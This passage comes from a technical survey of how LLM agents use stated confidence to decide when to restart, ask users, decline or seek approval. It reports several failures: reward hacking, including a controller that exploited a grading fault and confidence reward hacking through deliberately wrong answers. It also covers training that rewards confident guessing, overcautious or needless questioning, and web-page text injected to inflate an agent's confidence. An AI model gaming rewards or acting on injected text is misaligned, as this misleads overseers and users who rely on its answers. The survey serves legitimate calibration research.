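The wording of the prompt could explain some of this. In their main prompt, Li and colleagues asked at each tool call how likely the step was to find useful information, not how likely the task was to succeed. They also tried two prompts about the final answer, using one model on two of the benchmarks. Confidence was still a weak guide early on and became a much better one near the end.

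### Changes of direction

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent gives up one line of search and tries another. In one example, the agent had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters who had taught a Nobel laureate, and its confidence fell from 70% to 60%. When it searched for both clues together, its confidence fell to 55%, but it then opened a page about Francis L. Bartels, the right answer. A controller with a 60% threshold would have interrupted the agent at this combined search.

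Agents often change approach during a run. Li and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found at least one in 87% of BrowseComp runs, averaging 8.5 per run. A manual check showed that this search misses about a quarter of the changes. In the five steps before the last change, the correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after it, the correlation had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5.

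Hard questions might cause both more switching and less reliable confidence, so Li and colleagues repeated the test within groups of similar difficulty for one model, GLM-4.7. On the hard BrowseComp questions, the AUROC rose from 0.49 just before the last switch to 0.74 five steps after it, and it rose by a similar amount on the easier ones. But the agent has also seen more evidence by those later steps, so switching may not be the whole cause. A controller also can't use the last switch as a cue, because a switch can be identified as the last only after the run ends.

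Halfway through GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs, a second model gave a somewhat better signal than the agent's own stated confidence. The second model, GLM-5.1, read the unfinished runs and looked for repeated failed searches. Its signal had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence. At the end of the runs, stated confidence was better, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for GLM-5.1's signal.

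### Reflecting compared with restarting

Li and colleagues then ran AUQ and BrowseConf-Neg on the same research questions with two of the models. AUQ reflected whenever confidence dropped below 0.8, and BrowseConf-Neg restarted whenever the final confidence was below 0.9. The step counts included all reflection and repeated attempts. For a similar number of steps, restarting was more accurate than reflecting with both models on all three benchmarks, and its accuracy kept rising with each extra attempt.

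This is good evidence for restarting on web research, though how far it extends is uncertain. AUQ kept reflecting until its confidence passed the threshold or it ran out of steps, so the agent could stop once it was confident enough, even if its plan hadn't improved. Both thresholds came from the original papers, and BrowseConf was developed for this kind of question. Li and colleagues didn't test restarts in ALFWorld or WebShop, so their results don't contradict AUQ's gains there.

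Searching and reading leave the web as it was, so a research agent can change direction or start again without having to undo anything. A coding agent's commands create and change files, which limits what it can do next. Li and colleagues expected early confidence to be more informative in such tasks, and tested this on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks:

| Model | AUROC at 20% of the run | At 50% | At 70% | At the end |
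|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

At the halfway point, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78, clearly better than on the research tasks. Agents also changed direction less often, switching at least once in half of the runs and 2.1 times per run on average. This fits the explanation, but command-line tasks differ from web research in other ways. For example, failed commands return error messages.

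Reflection may therefore be more useful in coding than in research, but Li and colleagues didn't compare the two controllers on TerminalBench. Restarting is also harder in coding, because the developer first has to restore the files to their original state. If the agent has already sent a message or made a payment, it could do so again after a restart, so some actions need human approval beforehand.

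### A baseline that only counts steps

A controller can also ignore what the agent says and look only at how many steps it has taken. Lin and colleagues fitted a small model that predicts success from the step number alone, and compared it at every step with the agent's stated chance of completing the task:

| Model and task | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, step number |
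|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.209 | 0.021 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.768 | 0.650 | 0.009 |

In ALFWorld, the step number was a much better predictor than stated confidence, because successful runs tend to finish early and most runs still going near the 50-step limit fail. On HotpotQA, where the agent took only about three steps per question, neither signal was reliably better. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions, stated confidence ranked runs significantly better than the step number, whose AUROC was 0.495, but the model was badly overconfident. Stated confidence therefore adds information on only some tasks, and a developer has to measure it on their own task.

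The step-number model had the advantage of being fitted to labelled runs. Recalibrating Qwen3.5-9B's stated confidence on the same kind of data reduced its calibration error to 0.008 but raised its AUROC to only 0.549.

Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC of 0.293 means its confidence was usually higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. Part of this may come from comparing readings across different steps. If confidence stays high while the successful runs finish, the late readings will be high and mostly from failures, even if confidence ranks the runs correctly at any one step.

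The error in stated confidence also changes direction during a task. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's stated chance of success was 12 points too low on average in the first ten steps and 42 points too high in the last ten of the 50 steps. A single correction fitted to all steps can't fix both errors. On HotpotQA, where the same drift appeared, such a correction reduced the early error but left the late one almost unchanged. A controller can allow for this by raising its threshold as the number of steps increases, as Conformal Thinking does with tokens, or by using the step number and the stated confidence together. Neither method can use Li and colleagues' halfway point, because the agent doesn't know how long the run will be until it ends.

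## Asking, declining or handing over to a person

An agent sometimes has to stop and involve a person, because replanning and restarting can't supply a fact that only the user knows or give the agent permission to spend the user's money. It should ask when the request is unclear, decline when it can't find the answer, and seek approval when its next action is risky or impossible to undo.

These cases don't line up with high and low confidence. Here are three requests to a booking agent, with invented confidence values:

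| Request | Confidence | What is missing | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Book me a flight to Copenhagen on Friday", when there are two flights | 0.5 | The traveller's preference | Ask |
| "Will this fare be lower tomorrow?" | 0.5 | A fact that neither side can find out | Decline |
| "Book the cheapest flight on Friday", which is non-refundable | 0.99 | Consent to a payment that can't be undone | Seek approval |

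A controller that stops whenever confidence is below 0.8 would treat the first two requests alike and buy the ticket in the third.

### Separating unclear requests from unknown answers

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) separates the first two cases by having a model write several clarified versions of a request and then answer each one. The total entropy of the answers Y splits into two parts:

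H(Y) = I(Y; C) + E[H(Y | C)]

C is the clarification. The first part measures how much the answers differ between clarifications, and the second measures how much they vary within one. Suppose "How old was the architect when the opera house opened?" could equally mean Utzon or Peter Hall, and the model always gives one age for Utzon and another for Hall. The entropy is 1 bit, all of it from the unclear question. If the question names Utzon and the model answers 54 half the time and 55 the other half, the entropy is still 1 bit, but all of it comes from the model's uncertainty about his age. The agent should ask the user in the first case and search in the second.

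Answering several versions of every request takes a lot of computation. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, instead has the agent state at each step how confident it is in the next action, given its current understanding of the task, and how uncertain it is about the request. The second number runs from 0 for a complete request to 1 for one that lacks critical details, and the agent asks for clarification when it is 0.5 or higher. Matsnev tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks, after removing details such as a product's colour from half of the tasks.

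Matsnev scored the agents by F1, which combines the share of vague requests that led to a question with the share of questions that were needed. Using two numbers gave an average F1 about 0.21 higher than the better of two methods that use a single confidence score. The results were still weak. F1 averaged 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on the shopping tasks, while an agent that asked about every task would have scored 0.67. On the shopping tasks, the agents chose correctly between asking and proceeding only 49% of the time. GPT-5.1 missed about 90% of the vague shopping requests, perhaps because a request for a shirt that doesn't specify a colour can still be met correctly.

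Assessing the request may also distract the agent from the task. The average success rate over all models and benchmarks was 28.6% with a single confidence score and 27.0% with Matsnev's method. The difference could be due to chance, but in some of the failed runs the agent spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was clear. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) avoids this in coding agents by separating the search for missing information from the coding.

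### A robot that asks when two actions are plausible

KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, decides when a robot should ask for help:

1. A language model proposes several next actions and gives each a probability.
2. The robot keeps every action whose probability reaches a cutoff. These actions are its prediction set.
3. If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out. If it contains more than one, the robot asks a person to choose.

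The developer sets the cutoff using tasks whose right action is known. With 99 such tasks and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the tenth-lowest probability that the model gave to a right action. On a new task of the same kind, the set then contains the right action at least 90% of the time.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.2 and someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.6 and the metal one 0.35, the robot asks which bowl to use. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.10, the robot takes the plastic bowl.

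Unlike LYNX's threshold, this cutoff limits errors, because a person chooses whenever the set has more than one action. The robot does the right thing at least 90% of the time if the person chooses correctly. A robot that always asked would meet the same target, so KnowNo is useful only if it asks less often. The set also doesn't show why it has more than one action. The user may have a preference, or the model may not know that metal is dangerous in a microwave.

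### Choosing the most useful question

A booking can have far too many combinations to list, so the agent has to choose which detail to ask about. SAGE-Agent, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, gives each possible tool call a probability π and picks the question with the highest expected value of perfect information:

EVPI(q) = E[highest π after the answer to q] − highest π now

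*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018) had used the same idea to rank clarifying questions about online posts.

Suppose a traveller wants to fly to Copenhagen on Friday, and there are three departure times and two cabins. SAGE-Agent treats every value of a missing detail as equally likely, so each of the six bookings has a probability of 1/6. Asking about the time would leave two bookings and raise the highest probability to 1/2, a gain of 1/3. Asking about the cabin would leave three bookings and raise it to 1/3, a gain of 1/6, so the agent asks about the time.

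To avoid repetition, SAGE-Agent subtracts 0.5 from a question's value for each earlier question about the same detail. This penalty can prevent a useful question. If the traveller replies only "not the morning", four bookings remain, and the agent asks about the cabin next. The answer leaves two flights, each with a probability of 1/2. Asking about the time again would settle the choice, a gain of 1/2, but the penalty cancels that gain, so the agent books one of the two flights with a 1/2 chance of choosing the wrong one.

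The formula also treats all wrong details as equally bad. Suppose a booking has two possible dates and 30 possible seats, all equally likely. Asking about the seat raises the probability of the most likely booking from 1/60 to 1/2, while asking about the date raises it only to 1/30. The agent would ask about the seat, although a wrong date could cost the traveller the whole fare. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) instead compares asking with acting by their effect on the value of the task. Its method chooses the question that most reduces entropy only in the special case where asking carries no penalty and reducing uncertainty is the only goal.

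Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent with GPT-4o on tasks such as booking travel and editing documents. This table compares it with the most accurate of four other methods for each type of request:

| Type of request | Correct tool calls, best other method | Questions per task | Correct tool calls, SAGE-Agent | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 55.7% | 2.56 | 59.7% | 1.39 |
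| Complete | 68.1% | 2.10 | 71.7% | 1.08 |
| Impossible as stated | 65.3% | 2.63 | 67.3% | 1.26 |

SAGE-Agent's main advantage is that it asks roughly half as many questions. It still asked about one question per task when the request was already complete. A language model played the user, so the test doesn't show how many questions a real person would tolerate.

### Calling a tool, asking or declining

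*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests whether models can tell these situations apart. Each of its 3,652 questions requires a tool. The model can call one, ask for a missing detail, say that it can't help, or answer directly. Answering directly is always wrong because the model would have to invent the answer. In one example, the user asks for a student's grades, but the only tool retrieves student records.

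The scores are F1 averaged over the types of response, from 0 to 100. Ross and colleagues graded models in two ways, by the probabilities they gave to four prepared responses and by having GPT-4 Turbo classify what they wrote:

| Model | Prepared responses | Written responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.8 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.8 | – |
| GPT-4o | – | 61.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 64.6 |
| 8B model, ordinary tool training | 31.9 | 34.8 |
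| 8B model, also trained for When2Call | 52.4 | 66.1 |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their typical mistakes are more informative than their scores. The Llama models called tools in nearly every situation. The Qwen models rarely said they couldn't help, and instead made up an answer or asked the user for more information. Asking is pointless when the agent lacks a tool it needs, because the user's reply can't provide one.

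Training can also make a model too cautious. When Ross and colleagues added When2Call examples to the training of a 4-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on ordinary tool calls fell from 57.9% to 51.7%. Accuracy fell only to 54.0% when they trained the model on pairs of right and wrong responses.

Suri and colleagues used SAGE-Agent's probabilities in reinforcement learning on the same data. They multiplied the reward for a tool call by the model's certainty about the call, and the reward for a question by one minus that certainty. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on written responses rose from 36.5% to 65.2%, compared with 55.0% for training without these weights. On prepared responses it rose only from 34.5% to 35.9%, so the gain depends heavily on the grading. The weights also don't help the model decide when to decline, because declining always has a weight of 1.

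### Predicting what each action would lead to

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, replace the single confidence score with predictions about each action the agent could take next. Their controller, SURE-Act, chooses among four: ask the user, search without changing anything, make a change that the agent can undo, or make one that it can't. For each action, a small model reads the last twelve turns and predicts three outcomes, which the controller combines into

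Q = s − λc − ηr

Here, s is the predicted success of the task, c is the cost of the interaction, and r is the risk of a critical error, meaning an irreversible action taken without the required authorisation. The weights λ and η are both 1.

Suppose booking now has s = 0.7, c = 0.1 and r = 0.3, which gives a score of 0.3. Asking first has s = 0.8, c = 0.3 and r = 0.05, which gives 0.45, so the controller asks. With these weights, completing the task after an unauthorised payment scores no lower than failing harmlessly, so a developer whose agent handles money would probably want a much larger η.

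To train the small model, Liu and colleagues needed to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. They saved the state of ToolSandbox, a simulated set of tools and users, at 1,036 decision points. From each point, they tried every permitted action by forcing it for one turn and then letting the agent finish the task. This gave 3,115 outcomes, which they used to train the model to predict how each action would turn out and to rank the actions at each point.

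If the controller chooses the same type of action three times in a row, it returns control to the original agent, not to a person, for the rest of the task. It does this before the third action is carried out.

Without this stopping rule, the controller intervened at 93% of decision points and lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. With it, the controller intervened at 23% and raised the score by 0.034. On 89 new task families, the gains were 0.058 for Qwen3-4B, 0.022 for Qwen3-8B and 0.025 for Qwen3-14B. The confidence intervals for the 4B and 8B gains include zero when Liu and colleagues allow for differences between task families.

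It is also unclear how much the predictions contribute. In the same test, SURE-Act gained 0.028, while a controller that intervened about as often but always used the same action gained 0.008. The difference could be due to chance. On the new task families, the predictions were no better than chance at identifying the best action. The training data are also noisy. When Liu and colleagues repeated the process, the best action changed at 48% of the decision points they rechecked.

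The SURE-Act controller chose to ask the user in only 0.36% of decisions, even though asking was often the best action. Liu and colleagues built 24 pairs of tasks in which a fact was missing. In one version of each pair, the agent could look the fact up in the simulated environment, and in the other, only the user knew it. SURE-Act preferred searching in both versions of all 24 pairs. It also increased critical errors by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points in every evaluation that reported them, so Liu and colleagues describe the gains as better task performance, not better safety.

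Liu and colleagues also let the controller hand over to a person in simulated customer service, and it did so at all 6,771 decision points. A fault in the grading caused this. The researchers had cut the training runs short, and the grader gave zero to any run that hadn't ended by itself. Handing over was the only action that ended a run immediately, so no other action could score above zero. A developer who trains a handover rule has to let the other options run to completion.

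### How often deployed agents stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies real use of AI agents, mostly the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

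These were the most common reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about a quarter of the stops were to clarify a vague request or get approval. A model categorized the stops, and the data don't show whether the questions were necessary. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

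### The cost of involving a person

An agent can treat a person as an accurate but expensive tool. Five minutes of review at $30 an hour costs $2.50, as much as 125 searches at two cents each. If the reviewer is right 98% of the time and a wrong answer costs $20, then under the rule for tool calls the agent should hand the task over when its confidence is below 0.98 − 2.50/20 ≈ 0.86. If a wrong answer costs $5, the threshold falls to 0.48.

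Unnecessary questions also become more common when most requests are clear. GLM-4.7, which had the best results on Matsnev's shopping tasks, asked a question on about 83% of the vague requests and about 39% of the complete ones (the second figure is calculated from the reported scores). Half of those tasks were vague. If only 10 of every 100 requests were vague, it would ask a question on about 8 of the vague requests and about 35 of the complete ones, so roughly four out of five questions would be unnecessary. A developer therefore has to set the threshold on a realistic mix of requests.

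*Stable Decision Routing in Agentic Financial AI via Self-Reported Uncertainty Signals* uses an agent's stated uncertainty to choose which credit applications go to human reviewers. In a test on 300 synthetic applications with deliberate alterations, decisions flipped 69% less often with this method than with simple rules that sent a similar share to review. Stable decisions make the reviewers' workload easier to plan, but the result doesn't show that the reviewers received the applications the agent would have got wrong.

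### Approval whatever the confidence

For an irreversible action, the confidence needed to skip approval can be too high to verify. Suppose approval takes a traveller five seconds, worth about four cents at $30 an hour, and always catches a mistake that would cost $300. By Chow's rule, the agent should buy without approval only if its confidence is above 1 − 0.04/300, or 99.987%. To show with 95% confidence that purchases above a given confidence threshold are that reliable, a developer would need about 22,500 test purchases without an error. Current confidence signals are far less precise than that. In Matsnev's tests, GPT-5.1's confidence was too high on every benchmark, with a calibration error of 0.24 to 0.66.

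An agent can also be right about what the user wants but lack permission to do it. A fixed rule deals with this by requiring approval for certain actions, however confident the agent is. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, Claude Code needs permission to run shell commands, edit files or read files outside its starting folder, unless the user turns on automatic approval.

New users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening. It argues that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

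Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt people far less. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls through its public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent making 50 calls per task would need approval about once every two or three tasks. The rate varies widely between uses, though. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and an agent that sends emails all day would need approval constantly.

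The developer also has to decide in advance which actions are irreversible, and a tool's name may not be enough to tell. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup, and a shell command can do almost anything. When the effect is uncertain, it is safer to require approval by default and to show the person the exact action, such as the flight, date and price of a booking, instead of asking only whether to continue.

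## When the confidence is wrong: harms and repairs

Approval rules cover a few irreversible actions. For all other actions, an agent with a controller acts on its confidence signal, so an error in the signal can lead directly to a wrong action.

### From a wrong number to a wrong action

In the earlier example, a wrong answer costs 10 units, a tool call costs 1, and the agent is right 90% of the time after a call, so it should call the tool when its confidence is below 80%. Suppose a model is right on 70% of some kind of question but reports 90% confidence. The agent answers directly, at an average cost of 10 × 0.3 = 3 units, when calling the tool would have cost an average of 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. If a unit is worth two cents, the extra unit per question adds up to $20,000 over a million such questions.

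An underconfident model makes an agent waste money on tool calls it doesn't need. If the model is right 90% of the time but reports 70% confidence, the agent calls the tool at a cost of 2, when answering directly would have cost 1 on average.

The harm depends on whether the error moves the number across the threshold:

| True chance of being right | Reported confidence | What the agent does | Loss per question |
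|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | Answers, should call | 1 |
| 70% | 30% | Calls, correctly | 0 |
| 90% | 70% | Calls, should answer | 1 |
| 90% | 99% | Answers, correctly | 0 |
| 20% | 90% | Answers, should call | 6 |

When the true chance p and the reported confidence are on opposite sides of the threshold t, the loss is 10 × |p − t|. Otherwise it is zero. The 40-point error in the second row would make a calibration score much worse, but it causes no loss here. With a threshold of 0.8, overconfidence can lose up to 8 units on a question and underconfidence at most 2. If the threshold were below 0.5, underconfidence could lose more than overconfidence.

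Overconfidence is also harder to notice than underconfidence, which leads to unneeded calls that appear on the bill. When an overconfident agent skips a call it should have made, the skipped call leaves no record, so the developer finds out only by checking the agent's answers.

### Training that rewards guessing

Reasoning models are usually trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so nothing in the training keeps that confidence accurate.

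In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA. Its accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. After training, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 and a calibration error of 0.37, the same scores it would get by reporting 100% for every answer. With the values above, an agent using this confidence would never call the tool and would lose an average of 3.7 units per question, compared with 2 if it called the tool every time.

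Training on human preferences can have a similar effect. Leng and colleagues found that the reward models used in this training give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence (cited in Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025, *Rewarding Doubt*).

Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many topics and measures how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining when they don't know. In figures published in October, the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). In figures published in November, it was 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The OpenAI and Claude models ran at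 maximum effort.

A high guessing rate doesn't mean a model knows less. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 54, while Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, which fits the figures for both Gemini models, Opus 5.5 got about 65% right and 17% wrong, compared with 58% and 5% for Carbon. Opus 5.5 would then be the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.6 times the reward for a right one, and Carbon would be better if the penalty is higher. The test also measures whether a model chooses to answer, not how confident it is. A model might guess because it overestimates its chances, or because its training rewarded guessing even at low confidence.

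### Confidence after longer reasoning

More reasoning usually improves accuracy, but it can also make a model more confident in its wrong answers. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every reasoning depth. Because every answer was wrong, a model's calibration error on these questions equals its average confidence. From the lowest reasoning setting to the highest, this error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

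*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-OSS-20B began by expressing doubt about a factual question. As it reasoned further, it invented details that fit its guess, treated them as evidence, and ended with a confident wrong answer. With more reasoning, models also attempted more of the questions they should have declined.

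The largest increase in overconfidence comes from *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), in which Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated how confident experts were in published scientific statements. On statements from the UN's climate panel, its estimates were 6% too high on average with no reasoning and 21.3% too high with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. This is weaker evidence for designing a controller because the model was overconfident about scientific statements rather than its own answers.

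Other results suggest the opposite. *Beyond Binary Rewards* cites a 2025 study by Yoon and colleagues that found reasoning models express their confidence better than other models. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) tested models on tasks with several valid solutions. As the tasks got harder, models with short chains of thought found a smaller share of the solutions but stayed just as confident, while models with long chains became less confident.

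The content of the reasoning may explain much of the disagreement. When a task has several solutions, a longer search turns up ones the model had missed, which is evidence that its first answer was incomplete. But more reasoning about a fact the model never learned can only elaborate on a guess. The measures also differ, and confidence in wrong answers can rise while overall calibration improves if the model gets many more questions right.

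*Beyond Calibration* (2026) found both effects in newer models. It compared the confidence that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated before and after solving a problem. Confidence stated afterwards was often better calibrated and better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. But on logic problems, Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. A developer who fits a threshold at one reasoning effort should therefore refit it before changing the setting.

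### Stated and internal confidence

A model's activations can be a better guide to its chance of being right than the confidence number it writes. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer each question 50 times and trained a probe on its hidden states to predict the share of right answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the true share, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence.

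They then trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model would state, and compared the two probes' directions in the model's activations. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It was below 0.04 at every layer, about the same as for two random directions. The model seems to store its likelihood of being right separately from the confidence it will state.

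Miao and Ungar also report that the two signals oppose each other when the model has to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same response. The signals' cosine similarity reached +0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it had to do both. They call this the "Reasoning Contamination Effect", but their experiment can't show that reasoning caused it. The prompt asked for the confidence first and the solution second, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The effect must come from the instruction to do both tasks or from the different wording of the prompts. Asking for confidence separately may still be safer, because artificially shifting the stated number in a joint response also lowered accuracy.

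Wording is another form of stated confidence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, had a language model score how decisive each reasoning step sounded, from 0 to 1, and compared this with internal signals. They tested two ordinary models and versions of them trained on long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1. These are the results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions:

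| Model | Decisiveness of the wording | Internal confidence, using hidden states | Internal confidence, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The training made both models sound much less certain, but Llama's internal confidence rose slightly and Qwen's changed much less than its wording. The models had picked up a hesitant style, with frequent self-questioning and corrections. A controller that treats "wait" and "maybe" as signs of doubt would therefore react differently to a model before and after this training, even if its internal confidence stayed about the same. Prompting reasoning models to express their uncertainty faithfully didn't close the gap between their wording and their internal confidence.

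The two studies mean different things by internal confidence. Miao and Ungar trained their probe on graded answers to detect whatever in the activations predicts success. Gani and colleagues used signals without such training, and those can be badly wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, QwQ-32B got 11% of the questions right, while its internal confidence averaged 0.82 by one measure and 0.61 by another. The signals also differed on the same text. Across whole chains, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence based on token probabilities, but only 0.10 with agreement among resampled steps. An internal signal isn't necessarily accurate, so developers have to test it against right and wrong answers, as they would any other signal.

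### Text that moves the number

Anyone who can add text to the prompt may be able to change a model's stated confidence. Miao and Ungar added ten notes to the same request, each meant to produce a different level of confidence. They then collected questions for which the same model had stated confidence both above 75% and below 25%. The questions hadn't changed, so only the notes and chance could explain the difference.

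Miao and Ungar wrote the notes themselves and didn't test text that reaches an agent through a tool, but tool output goes into the same prompt. Suppose a web page gives a wrong birth year for Utzon and adds that experts have verified it and that any answer based on it deserves full confidence. If this raises the agent's stated confidence from 0.6 to 0.9, the agent stops searching and gives the wrong age.

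Recalibration works poorly when a note on a web page raises the model's confidence. The note affects only the answers that rely on that page, so it can move a wrong answer above right ones, and no single threshold can then separate them. If a phrase in the developer's own prompt raises every confidence value by a similar amount, the order of the answers stays the same and a higher threshold fixes the problem.

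A retrieved page may contain a note that tells the model how confident to be. The developer can ask for confidence in a separate request that leaves out the retrieved text, but this also removes the real evidence for the answer. The developer can also measure how often several sampled answers agree, which is harder to manipulate with such a note. However, samples that all read the same false page may repeat the same error. Checking the page's claim against a second, independent page helps test whether the claim is true.

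### Rescaling the number

The simplest repair is a formula that converts reported confidence into a better estimate. Temperature scaling turns the confidence c into log-odds, divides by a number T and converts back:

ln(c′ / (1 − c′)) = ln(c / (1 − c)) / T

The developer fits the temperature, T, on answers already marked right or wrong. For a model that reports 90% and is right 70% of the time, T is about 2.6. A reported 99% then becomes 85%, and a reported 80% becomes 63%. With the threshold still at 80%, the agent now answers directly only when the model reports at least 97.3%, so it makes tool calls it used to skip.

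Temperature scaling always leaves 50% at 50%, and it can't move a value from one side of 50% to the other. If an agent reports 90% on questions that it gets right 30% of the time, no value of T is enough. Platt scaling adds a constant:

ln(c′ / (1 − c′)) = a × ln(c / (1 − c)) + b

A negative b lowers every value and can bring 90% down to 30%.

When T and a are positive, both formulas turn a higher reported confidence into a higher corrected one, so the AUROC stays the same. For the model from *Beyond Binary Rewards* that reports nearly 100% every time, the best possible correction replaces 100% with 63%. The corrected confidence still doesn't distinguish between questions, but it leads the controller to call the tool on every question, which is the right choice for the set as a whole.

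A better ranking needs more information than the confidence score contains, and the model's activations are one source of it. Miao and Ungar used their first probe to correct the model's stated confidence. For each question, they recalibrated the probe's estimate, then shifted the activations along the direction for stated confidence by the amount that should make the model state that estimate. On competition mathematics, this reduced the calibration error from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points for Mistral-7B, from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B.

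Steering the model's stated confidence takes a lot of compute, because each final value was the average of 50 stated confidences. It is useful mainly when a person reads the number, since a controller could read the probe's estimate directly.

### Rewards for honest confidence

A more ambitious repair is to train the model to state accurate confidence. The training has to reward honesty, which it can do with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best average score for reporting the true probability.

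Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, has the model give an answer, analyse its doubts and state a confidence q. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward is

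p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

In the last form, the penalty (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the model gets the highest average reward by reporting its actual chance of being right. At p = 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.45. When q equals p, the average reward is p², so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If "55" has a 60% chance of being right and "54" has a 30% chance, their average rewards are 0.36 and 0.09.

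Without the reward for a right answer, the Brier score encourages a model to give obviously wrong answers with zero confidence, which would make it perfectly calibrated but useless. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, honestly reported as 60% confidence, would earn −0.24 on average. Saying that Utzon was three years old, with a confidence of zero, would earn 0, the highest score possible.

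Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards allow it. In this table, the last column follows from their formulas and compares an honest best answer with one that is certainly wrong:

| Reward | Right answer earns | Wrong answer earns | When a deliberately wrong answer pays better |
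|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 1 | 0 | Never, but honest confidence earns nothing extra |
| Brier score only | −(1 − q)² | −q² | Whenever the model is unsure |
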